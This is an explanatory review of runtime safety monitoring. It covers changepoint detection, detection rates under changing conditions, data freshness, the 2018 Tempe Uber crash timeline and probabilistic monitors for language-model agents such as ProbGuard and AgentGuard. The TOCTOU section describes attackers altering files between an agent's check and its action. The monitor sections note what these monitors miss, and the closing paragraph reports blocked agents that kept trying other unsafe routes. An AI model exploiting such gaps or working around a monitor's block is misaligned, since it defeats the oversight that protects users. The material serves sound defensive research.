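A single slip may be bad luck or the first sign of ice. *Robust Bayesian inference in complex models with possibility theory* (2022) notes that when data arrive one at a time, only later observations can show whether an unusual observation was an outlier or the start of a change. The software also needs some prior estimate of how long conditions last, because without one the most likely explanation would be that conditions change at every observation.

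Ross includes such assumptions in his monitor for processes that can go wrong and recover. The software keeps a probability for each possible time of the latest change and for whether the process is now normal or faulty. A simplified version for the ramp assumes slip probabilities of 1% when dry and 10% on ice, a one-in-1,000 chance that ice forms before any given crossing, and no thaw. After 100 crossings without a slip, the probability of ice is about 1%, and it is still about 1% after 10,000. One slip then raises it to 10%, and a second slip on the next crossing raises it to 53%.

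A long safe record no longer delays the reaction, because the software allows for ice forming at any time. The result depends on guesses about how often ice forms and how slippery it is.

Ross's model also keeps a fixed description of normal operation, learned before monitoring begins. If the process recovers, the software can return to that description instead of relearning it, and gradual deterioration cannot change what counts as normal. For a parameter that drifts continuously, Ross monitors the probability that it is still within an acceptable range, so a change too small to matter need not raise an alarm, even if it is clear in the data.

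### Changed conditions

Some apparent changes are only moves between recurring conditions. A camera may detect pedestrians less reliably at night even though neither the camera nor its software has changed. The daytime record should be kept, because it will be relevant again in the morning. A worn lens, however, makes that record wrong even in daylight.

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) keep a separate record for each recurring condition, such as a clear day or a rainy night. They tested this on a neural network that detects objects in driving images. The table shows how many of the people in the images the network found. The estimates include a weak prior worth two observations.

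| Situation | People found | Estimated detection rate | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65.3% | 0.01% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65.0% | 0.05% |
| Rainy, night | 218 of 375 | 58.1% | 0.5% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 25.0% | 8.3% |

After n observations, the share of uncertainty is 2/(n + 2). The combined rate hides both the poor result in fog and how little data supports it. If a vehicle drove from a clear day into fog, its detection rate would fall sharply, and a change detector that used only the combined rate could wrongly attribute the drop to a change in the network.

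When the system is unsure of the situation, CUBICS divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If clear weather has a probability of 80% and fog 20%, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 failures to the clear record and 0.2 to the fog record. This ignores that a miss is also evidence of fog. If the network misses 35% of people in clear weather and 75% in fog, Bayes' rule raises the probability of fog after a miss from 20% to 35%. Dividing by the original probabilities therefore makes the miss rates in the two situations look more alike than they are.

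Wrong labels also mislead, especially where data are scarce. Herd and colleagues moved daytime results into the records for harder situations and found that even a small share visibly raised the estimated detection rate in fog. By their formula, moving 1% of the clear daytime results would raise that estimate from 25% to about 51%. They report that mislabelling does not lead to falsely precise estimates, but by the same formula the share of uncertainty would fall from 8.3% to 3%.

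Defining situations more narrowly leaves less data for each one. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, and the experiment included only one truck on a foggy night, which the network missed. Situations that the designers did not list have no record.

CUBICS also assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays constant. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that it never discounts old observations, so it would react slowly to the worn lens. They leave discounting to future work. Discounting would be hardest to apply to fog, because a discount based on elapsed time could erase those 22 observations before the vehicle met fog again.

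### Slow gains and prompt losses of confidence

Another response to misleading old evidence is to give a bad result more weight than Bayes' rule allows. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, do this for claims in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe. They reason that a violation calls for prompt action, while its absence is only weak evidence that accumulates slowly.

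Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. After r successes and s failures, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). In the simulation by Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, a neural network detects traffic cones at roadworks. A video frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance, and the software computes a new opinion from every ten frames.

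It then updates the claim in two steps. The first adds the new successes and failures to the old ones, as an ordinary Bayesian update would. The second moves part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the new opinion. For example, take a claim with 98 successes and no failures, followed by ten frames with two violations. The disbelief in the new opinion is 2/12, so the second step moves a sixth of the belief:

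| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ten frames | 98.0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| After adding the counts | 96.4% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| After the penalty | 80.3% | 17.9% | 1.8% |

The penalty removes the same share of belief no matter how long the safe record is. After 9,800 successes, the two violations would still lower belief to about 83%, while the ordinary update would leave it at almost 100%. This makes the method attractive when conditions might have changed.

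Recovery, however, takes much longer when the record is long. In the first example, belief returns to 95% after 33 sets of ten frames without a violation. With 9,800 earlier successes, recovery would take about 2,300 such sets, because the penalty in effect turns a sixth of all past successes into failures. A brief problem, such as cones hidden behind each other, could therefore lower confidence for a very long time.

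The new rule also handles occasional violations poorly, even when they occur at a steady and acceptable rate. If 1% of frames are violations, belief under the ordinary rule approaches 99%. Under the new rule, each penalty applies to the whole accumulated record, while each set of frames adds only ten observations. Belief would therefore fall to about 12% after 1,000 sets and continue towards zero. The size of the penalty also depends on how the designers group the frames. One violation moves about 8% of the belief if the software evaluates ten frames at a time, but only 1% if it evaluates 100.

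Herd, Heinemann and colleagues state that they chose responsiveness over a correct Bayesian posterior. Designers can therefore use the belief to trigger a review or a more cautious mode, but not as a failure rate in a mission-risk formula. The simulation shows belief falling after violations and then slowly recovering, but it does not compare the rule with a Bayesian one or measure whether the faster fall prevents accidents. The method also treats successive sets of frames as independent, although the same hidden cones may appear in several of them.

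A model that uses Bayes' rule can also react quickly after a long clean run if it allows for change, as Ross's does. Designers then have to supply a probability of change and a range of likely failure rates, which the subjective-logic rule does not need. If they want more caution, they can leave the probability as it is and stop the robot at a lower limit.

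## Delay between observing, checking and acting

A risk estimate describes the world at the time of the latest observation, but the system acts on it later. If the hazard moves in the meantime, an estimate that was correct when the sensor took its reading can be wrong by the time the brakes respond.

### Where the time goes

Suppose a car is travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, when an obstacle appears ahead. The durations in this table are made up, but the stages are typical:

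| Stage | What happens | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The sensor completes its next scan | 0.10 s | 2 m |
| Transmission | The data reach the computer | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| Inference | The software identifies the obstacle and predicts its path | 0.15 s | 3 m |
| Checking | The software calculates the risk and compares it with the limit | 0.20 s | 4 m |
| Action | The brakes build up force | 0.30 s | 6 m |
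| Total | | 0.80 s | 16 m |

Some of the methods described earlier would take much longer. Feng and colleagues' updates with five observations took up to 5.6 seconds, during which this car would travel more than 110 metres.

If the delay is known, the software can allow for it by predicting where the obstacle will be when the brakes take effect and calculating the risk for that moment. The prediction is less certain than the original reading, and the range of possible positions widens as the delay grows. Delay matters much less for a constant model parameter, such as a slip probability.

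### Age of information

Engineers measure how out of date a system's data are by the age of information. Ornee, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Safety Monitoring*, define it as

Δ(t) = t − U(t)

where t is the current time and U(t) is the time at which the sensor generated the newest reading received so far. If a reading takes two seconds to arrive, its age on arrival is already two seconds. The age then grows by one second every second until a newer reading arrives. A system that counts from the time of arrival will underestimate the age of its data.

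Ma and colleagues include the freshness of observations among the things a system should check before it acts. A simple check could reject any reading above a maximum age. A more informative one calculates how much the uncertainty has grown since the reading.

One of the simulations by Ornee and colleagues can illustrate the calculation. Agents, which could be cars or drones, move around a grid of 20 rows. Rows 1 to 6 are safe, rows 7 to 13 call for caution and rows 14 to 20 are dangerous. At each step, half of the agents have a 30% chance of moving one row towards the dangerous end and a 30% chance of moving one row away from it. Otherwise they stay in their row. Suppose that one of these agents last reported from row 11:

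| Age of the report, in steps | Standard deviation of the agent's row | Probability that the agent is in a dangerous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5.1% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 7.4% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 15.5% |

The average of the agent's possible positions is still row 11 after ten steps. A monitor that stored only this best estimate would therefore keep showing "caution", however long the agent had been silent.

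When the monitor should change its assessment depends on the penalty for each kind of error. In the simulation, the penalty is 100 points for classing a dangerous situation as "caution", but only 5 for classing a "caution" situation as dangerous. Assuming danger therefore gives a lower expected penalty once the probability of danger exceeds about 5/105, or 4.8%. In the example, the probability passes this threshold when the last report is four steps old, solely because no new report has arrived.

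### Choosing which update to request

Ornee and colleagues study a monitor that has fewer radio channels than agents, so it has to choose which agents to ask for an update. Two reports of the same age can differ greatly in how informative they still are, so always asking the agent with the oldest report may not be the best choice. The other half of the agents in the simulation rarely change rows, with a 5% chance of moving in each direction. If one of these last reported from row 11, the probability that it is in a dangerous row is about 0.05% after four steps and takes more than 20 steps to exceed 4.8%.

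The need for a new reading also depends on the agent's position. If an agent was last seen in row 1 or row 20, a new reading would probably not change its classification, but near a boundary between zones, a small movement can change it. Ornee and colleagues find that the monitor should request updates most often from agents near these boundaries, and that the area needing frequent updates spreads outwards as the reports age.

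Under their rule, Maximum Gain First, the software compares each agent's expected long-run loss if it requests an update now with the expected loss if it does not, including a penalty for using a channel. It then requests updates from the agents for which the benefit is largest. The researchers prove that an agent's latest reading and that reading's age contain everything in its history that is useful for this decision, because an agent's next move in the model depends only on its current position. The software can therefore calculate the benefit for each combination of position and age in advance.

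In simulations with different numbers of agents, asking the agent with the oldest report first led to up to 1.84 times the average loss of the new rule, and choosing agents at random led to up to 2.33 times the loss. The worst method, with up to 10.47 times the loss, also chose agents at random, but each agent queued its readings and sent the oldest first. Even a successful transmission could then deliver a reading that was long out of date. For a safety monitor, discarding old readings can be much better than delivering every reading in order.

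These results come only from simulations in which the software was given the exact probabilities of movement. If it classified a fast agent as slow, it would rely on old reports for too long. The method reduces only the delay caused by limited communication. Inference, checking and action can still add delay even when the monitor's data is current.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV testing an automated driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline from the system's records, which makes it possible to separate the causes of delay.

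The system classed each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It predicted the object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using the object's previous positions.

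| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | – |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | – |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | – |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | – |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | – |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | – |
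| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Steering plan no longer possible, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Suppression ends, alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |

The SUV was travelling at about 44 mph when it detected her and 39 mph just before it hit her. It had begun to slow down because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

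#### Discarded evidence

The system first detected the woman when the SUV was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. Over the next four seconds, she walked from the left-turn lanes across the left lane and into the SUV's lane. Her measured positions would have shown this sideways movement however the system classified her. But each time the system changed her classification, it treated her as a new object with no tracking history.

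Discarding old data can help when the world has changed, but here only the label had changed. The system could have stayed uncertain about the label while keeping the positions.

Part of the problem was misspecification, not missing history, since the system's models of vehicles and bicycles left out what she was doing. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the system had kept her in the same class long enough to use some of her previous positions. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because it assumed that vehicles and bicycles do so. The system also did not assign any object, even a pedestrian, the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but only if it kept classing the person as a pedestrian, and it never classed her as one.

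#### An outdated plan

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system detected that the woman was partly in the SUV's lane and planned to pass her on the right. The plan was based on a prediction that she would stay still, but she was walking to the right, into the SUV's planned path. The plan was obsolete 0.3 seconds later, after the SUV had travelled about six metres. A faster computer would not have made the plan sound, because the prediction was wrong from the start.

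#### Delayed action

The system recognised an emergency once it could no longer steer around the pedestrian. Uber, concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in such cases while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. The system did not alert the operator when the suppression began.

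After that second, the system was designed to brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, not just make it less severe. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

The limits on braking would have caused further delay. The system could decelerate by at most 7 m/s², and the deceleration could increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Reaching the maximum would therefore have taken 1.4 seconds, but only 1.2 seconds remained when the system recognised the emergency. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking within these limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. If the deceleration could have increased by 20 m/s² each second, as Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

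In Uber's simulation of the crash with revised software, the system correctly predicted the woman's path 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. Measured against that simulation, the original system lost more than three seconds to wrong predictions before the emergency and one second to the suppression.

#### The operator and Uber's changes

The operator was supposed to take over in an emergency. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked back at the road about one second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Records from her phone showed she had been streaming a video throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash.

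The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to address their tendency to become complacent about the automation. The system relied on the operator to compensate for its suppressed braking, but alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for a person to respond.

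Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three.

After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object, and to consider that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the suppression and allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable. It kept the Volvo safety systems active and put a second person in each test vehicle.

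In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and prevented the crash. A simulation of one known crash is weak evidence about other situations. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

#### More recent investigations

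A driverless Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old pedestrian in Santa Monica in January 2026. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) reports preliminary findings that the vehicle detected the child and braked heavily before the impact. A full timeline could show how much of the delay came from sensing, prediction or braking. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the case as ongoing in June 2026, so the causes of the crash had not yet been established.

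Detailed records are not always available. The NTSB (2026) investigated two fatal crashes involving Ford's partial automation system, BlueCruise. Neither vehicle recorded any braking or steering by the driver or the system just before the crash. The NTSB identified the lack of federal requirements for data recording as a safety issue. Without a record of what a system detected and predicted, investigators cannot tell whether it missed the hazard, predicted its path wrongly or responded too late.

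### When software checks a file and then uses it

Software agents have a similar problem when they act on files, messages or web pages that others can change. Suppose an agent reads a configuration file, judges it safe and then runs a program that loads the file. If someone replaces the file after the check but before the program loads it, the program runs with settings the agent never checked. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) vulnerability.

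Conventional software often avoids the problem by combining the check and the action into one "atomic" operation, which nothing can interrupt. An agent based on a language model usually reads the result of one tool, spends time interpreting it and then calls another tool. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) study how attackers could exploit the time between these calls.

Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, contains 66 tasks in simulated banking, travel, workplace and Slack environments. They took the tasks from an existing collection of 97, leaving out those about a different kind of attack and those that need only one tool call. They then examined the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand. In 56 tasks, an earlier call read something that a later call assumed had not changed, which makes an attack possible in principle but does not show that one succeeded.

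Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences with the language model GPT-4o:

| Defence | How it works | Result on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| State integrity monitoring | Stops the agent and alerts the user before a sequence of calls labelled as risky | Detected 25% of vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of those the agent produced |
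| Tool fusing | Combines two calls into one operation | Average gap in the Slack tasks fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

Prompt rewriting had little effect, probably because most requests already specified what the agent had to do. The monitor missed most vulnerabilities because it used only the tool descriptions. A language model had labelled each possible pair of tools in advance, without knowing the user's request or the agent's plan, but the same two calls can be harmless in one task and risky in another.

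With all three defences together, the share of executed trajectories with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. With 66 tasks, the first drop is only about three trajectories. The 12% is also surprisingly low, given that hand labelling found vulnerable plans for 55 of the 66 tasks. It may count only the vulnerabilities that the monitor detected, since detecting 14% of 55 vulnerable plans would give about eight, which is 12% of 66. If so, the fall to 8% is little evidence of any change in the vulnerabilities that the monitor missed.

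The shorter gap is the clearer improvement. If changes happen at random times, a gap that is 95% shorter is about 95% less likely to contain one. Lilienthal and Hong measured the gap but not how often real attacks succeeded. An attacker who can try many times might still succeed within a gap of 0.08 seconds.

Fusing also removes the time the model spends interpreting the first result. This works only if a simple program can perform the check, such as confirming that a meeting room is free before booking it. If the agent has to read a document and judge whether it is safe, it could record the document's version number when reading it, and the second tool could act only if the number is unchanged. The agent can then take as long as it needs, provided that the tool compares the version numbers and acts in a single operation.

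### Rechecking stored facts

The gap can last for days if an agent relies on stored notes, such as which web page to use or which command a program accepts. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) studies an agent that receives such notes before it starts work. Every note is correct at first, but the world then changes without warning. Rechecking a note takes actions that the agent could otherwise use for its tasks, so it has to decide which notes to recheck.

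#### How doubt grows

In the ERRAND model, a stored fact stops being true at a rate λ and becomes true again at a rate μ. A closed road may reopen, for example. Let q be the probability that the fact is currently out of date. If no new evidence arrives for a time Δ, this probability changes to

q(t + Δ) = q∞ + (q(t) − q∞) × e^(−κΔ)

where κ = λ + μ and q∞ = λ/κ. The probability moves towards the long-run value q∞, quickly at first and then more slowly.

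Suppose that λ is 0.002 per step and μ is 0.003. The long-run value of q is 0.002/0.005, or 40%. If the agent has just confirmed the fact, q is zero. It rises to 15.7% after 100 steps, 36.7% after 500 and 39.7% after 1,000. If the fact could not become true again, q would be 63% after 500 steps and would approach 100%.

The same formula applies after the agent finds that a fact is out of date. The probability then starts at 100% and falls towards 40%. ERRAND therefore keeps the old version of a fact in case it becomes true again.

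#### When a recheck is worthwhile

Let ℓ be the loss from using an outdated fact and g the gain from using a correct one. The value of finding out whether the fact is still true is the smaller of

q × ℓ and (1 − q) × g

A recheck is most valuable where the two expressions are equal, at q = g/(g + ℓ). It is less useful when the fact is almost certainly true, because it will probably just confirm the fact, or when the fact is almost certainly outdated, because the agent can stop using it without checking. With ℓ = 3 and g = 1, the two expressions are equal at 25%, so the agent uses the fact while q is below 25% and sets it aside once q is higher.

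This threshold gives the fact an expiry date. Wu and colleagues calculate the time until q crosses the threshold q\* as

τ = (1/κ) × ln(|q∞ − q| / |q∞ − q\*|)

In the example, a newly confirmed fact lasts 200 × ln(0.40/0.15), or about 196 steps. If the gain and the loss were equal, the threshold would be 50%, and the fact would not expire through time alone because q never rises above 40%.

To decide whether to recheck a fact, the software multiplies the value of the answer by how often the agent uses the fact and by how long the answer will remain useful, then reduces the result if the place to check is far away. It divides this by the number of actions required, and the agent rechecks only if the value per action exceeds a threshold, which rises when the budget for rechecks is tight. The agent also updates its beliefs whenever an ordinary task happens to show whether a fact is true, which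 requires no extra actions.

#### Results

Wu and colleagues ran an agent based on the language model Qwen3-8B for 2,000 steps in a simulated world of sites, paths and settings. The agent had 26 notes. Without rechecks, it succeeded in 85.8% of the steps that used a correct note and 6.3% of those that used an outdated one.

They compared ERRAND with an eager method that spent its budget on rechecks without weighing their value. The table shows success over all steps where rechecking could matter.

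| Most recheck actions per 100 steps | No rechecks | Eager rechecks | ERRAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 51.1% | 57.8% | 65.8% |
| 12 | 51.1% | 61.9% | 71.9% |
| 24 | 51.1% | 66.2% | 71.5% |

ERRAND gained almost nothing from a budget above 12 actions because it found no more rechecks worth making. With no limit, it used 11.0% of its steps for rechecks, while the eager method used 70.7% and still had a success rate 4.5 percentage points lower than ERRAND with a limit.

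The advantage was much smaller among the steps where the agent used a note. With a budget of 12 actions, ERRAND succeeded in 57.8% of these steps and the eager method in 56.0%. Most of ERRAND's overall advantage therefore came from other steps, including those where it avoided using an outdated note.

Wu and colleagues also tested a filter that withheld all the outdated notes and no others. With this filter, the agent succeeded in 70.9% of the steps where it used a note, but in only 53.8% overall. Withholding an outdated note keeps the agent from relying on false information, but the agent still lacks the correct information it needs for the task, which a recheck can supply.

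ERRAND depends heavily on good estimates of how likely each note is to be outdated. Replacing these with uncalibrated estimates lowered success by 13 percentage points, more than any other change the researchers tested. Removing the possibility that facts become true again lowered it by 5 points. When the researchers varied how fast the world changed, ERRAND's success rate stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%, while the success rate of a method that rechecked on a fixed schedule fell from 68.3% to 46.7% when the changes no longer matched the schedule.

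All of these tests took place in scripted worlds, and the agent received its notes at the start instead of writing them itself. The tests also measured task success, not harm, and the potential harm affects how long a fact can safely go unchecked. Suppose that using an outdated fact is 99 times as bad as using a correct one is good. With the rates in the earlier example, the threshold falls from 25% to 1%, and a confirmed fact expires after about five steps instead of 196. The agent would therefore have to recheck the fact almost every time it used it for a dangerous action, and act soon enough after the recheck that the fact could not change in between.

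## Estimating the risk of a language-model agent from its run so far

A monitor for a language-model agent has to work mainly from the agent's tool calls, their results and the changes they make to the environment. When a coding agent runs a test suite, for example, the monitor can record the call, the number of failed tests and any files that changed. These records take the place of a vehicle's sensor readings, and they can go out of date before the next call, as in the TOCTOU-Bench tasks.

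The monitor of a language-model agent has to estimate what the agent will do as well as what will happen after each action, because nobody can write down the rule by which the model picks its next tool. The underwater vehicle follows a rule that its designers know, so its monitor only has to estimate what happens after each action.

### From recorded runs to a Markov chain

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates both with a single Markov chain, which the software learns before the agent goes into service. In one example, a household agent cooking dinner must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

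The designers first identify the predicates, which are the yes-or-no conditions in the safety rule. In this example, the predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for ten minutes. The answers make up the abstract state, and the model includes nothing else. Three predicates allow eight combinations, and the designers remove any that are impossible.

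The software then runs the agent many times, turns each run into a sequence of abstract states and counts the moves between them. Let nᵢ be the number of recorded moves out of state i, nᵢⱼ the number that led to state j, and kᵢ the number of next states that the designers consider possible. The estimated probability of moving from i to j is

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

This is the Dirichlet update described earlier, with one pseudo-count for each possible move. If three moves are possible from a state and one of them never occurred in 30 observations from that state, that move gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%, instead of zero.

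The risk r(s) in state s is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from there. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 once the task has ended safely. For every other state,

r(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × r(s′)

where the sum covers all possible next states s′. A model checker solves these equations together.

Suppose, with made-up numbers and no pseudo-counts, that the software has recorded 34 runs. In state K, the stove is on and the agent is in the kitchen. From K, the agent turned off the stove and finished 30 times and left the kitchen 20 times. In state L, it is away and still within the time limit. From L, it returned in time 16 times and stayed away too long four times. The equations are

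r(K) = 0.4 × r(L)

r(L) = 0.2 + 0.8 × r(K)

and their solution is a risk of 11.8% in the kitchen and 29.4% outside it.

During a run, the monitor identifies the current abstract state and intervenes if the probability of staying safe, 1 − r, is below a threshold θ. With θ at 0.9, it intervenes as soon as the stove is on. At 0.8, it intervenes only when the agent leaves the kitchen. At 0.7, it never intervenes before the violation, because the probability of staying safe outside the kitchen is 70.6%. Each abstract state has only one risk value, so a small change in θ may have no effect or a very large one.

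ProbGuard updates the current state during a run but not its parameters. Even if the agent has left the kitchen at all three opportunities so far, the estimated probability that it will leave next time is still 40%.

### Results in simulated households

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested two responses. In one, the monitor stops the run. In the other, it adds a warning to the agent's prompt, and the agent chooses its next action again. The warning gives the rule at risk, the current state and the evidence for the prediction. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to carry out simulated household tasks from SafeAgentBench. The software learned each task's chain from 30 runs.

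| Response | θ | Unsafe | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 22% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 38% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 74% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 87% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 38% |

The last column assumes that no run counts as both unsafe and completed, which fits the total of 100% without a monitor.

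Warnings reduced unsafe runs by 65% while preserving 80% of the completed tasks. The strictest stopping rule reduced unsafe runs by 94%, but mostly by stopping nearly everything. Out of every 100 runs, it stopped about 38 that would have been unsafe and 49 that would have finished the task. About 44% of the runs it stopped would have been unsafe, hardly more than the 41% among all runs. About 20% of the few runs it allowed to continue were unsafe.

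Solving the equations took about 430 milliseconds per decision. Because the chain never changes during a run, the software can calculate the risk for every state in advance and look it up, which took less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states. This is negligible next to the time a language model needs to choose an action.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also compare ProbGuard with AgentSpec, a framework that checks each action against hand-written rules. They report only that ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. They give no unsafe or completion rates for AgentSpec on these tasks, so the comparison does not show which prevents more harm.

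### Results in a driving simulator

The second set of tests used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written logic. Apollo contains no language model, so these tests show that the method can monitor other kinds of system but provide no evidence about language-model agents. The baseline was REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close the car's speed and distances are to breaking a rule. The table gives the average warning time before a violation, in seconds.

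| Rule broken | ProbGuard, θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 | REDriver, strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, case 1 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| Red light, case 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Red light, case 3 | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| Collision, case 1 | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| Collision, case 2 | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
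| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe drives | 0% | 75% | 100% | – |

With θ at 0.3, the monitor intervenes only when the predicted probability of a violation is above 70%. It raised no false alarms at this setting, but some of its warnings came too late to be useful. The check takes about 0.1 seconds, so a warning due 0.01 seconds before a violation would arrive after it. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues suggest running the check only every 0.5 to 1 second, which could also delay the 0.34-second warning until after the collision.

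The longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, came at a setting with a 100% false-alarm rate. A monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every drive would warn even earlier. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so the table does not show which monitor warns earlier at the same false-alarm rate.

### Learning while the agent runs

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that also revises its model's parameters. Each time the agent uses a tool, the monitor records the old state, the action and the new state. A background program updates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies and periodically runs a model checker on the revised model. If a result crosses a threshold, the monitor can alert a person or respond automatically.

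AgentGuard's model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of action from the outcome of that action. Its probabilities therefore depend on which choices the agent is assumed to make. Suppose one tool leads to a successful repair 80% of the time and another 40%, and the agent chooses the better tool a quarter of the time. The agent's actual success rate is 50%, but AgentGuard's "maximum probability" of success is 80%, because the model checker calculates it for the best choice. The maximum probability of harm is calculated for the worst choice, so it is a cautious estimate. ProbGuard's Markov chain instead averages over the agent's past choices.

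A single run also provides little data to learn from. If 40 tool calls are spread over ten combinations of state and action, each combination has an average of only four observations. Koohestani mentions no prior, and if probabilities come from frequencies alone, a harmful outcome that has not yet occurred gets a probability of zero. A monitor could avoid this by starting with counts from earlier runs, as ProbGuard does, and adding counts from the current run. In the kitchen example, three departures in three opportunities would raise the probability of leaving only from 40% (20/50) to 43% (23/53). A large record of earlier runs would therefore hide unusual behaviour in the current run unless the designers gave the earlier runs less weight.

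Koohestani applied AgentGuard to RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. This proof of concept shows that AgentGuard's parts can work together, but it does not measure accuracy or overhead or compare AgentGuard with another monitor. There is therefore no evidence yet that AgentGuard's estimates are right or that they prevent harm. Koohestani also notes that developers have to define the states by hand and that repeatedly checking the whole model could become slow. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how to validate AI agents, treats AgentGuard as a local safeguard and points out that most such monitors are not linked to requirements, simulation results and audit records.

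### What the abstract state leaves out

The abstract state in the kitchen example omits how long the agent has been away, so the estimated risk is the same after one minute as after nine. For traffic rules with a deadline, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state. A countdown would also help with the stove, but the method uses the same transition probabilities throughout the countdown. It therefore assumes that the agent is as likely to come back in the next minute after nine minutes away as after one.

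Language-model agents are especially likely to violate this assumption, because the model chooses each action from a prompt that can contain the whole history of the run. Suppose that half of the 50 recorded decisions in the kitchen came from runs in which the user had also asked the agent to fetch a parcel. The agent left the kitchen 72% of the time in those runs and 8% of the time in the others. The chain averages these rates to 40% and gives a risk of 11.8% in both cases, but the actual risk is 34% with the parcel request and 1.7% without it. Designers could add a predicate for the request, but every new predicate can double the number of states, and designers have to know in advance which details matter.

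An intervention also becomes part of the run so far. ProbGuard learns its chain from runs without warnings, so its estimates may no longer apply once the agent has been warned. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they kept trying other unsafe routes.

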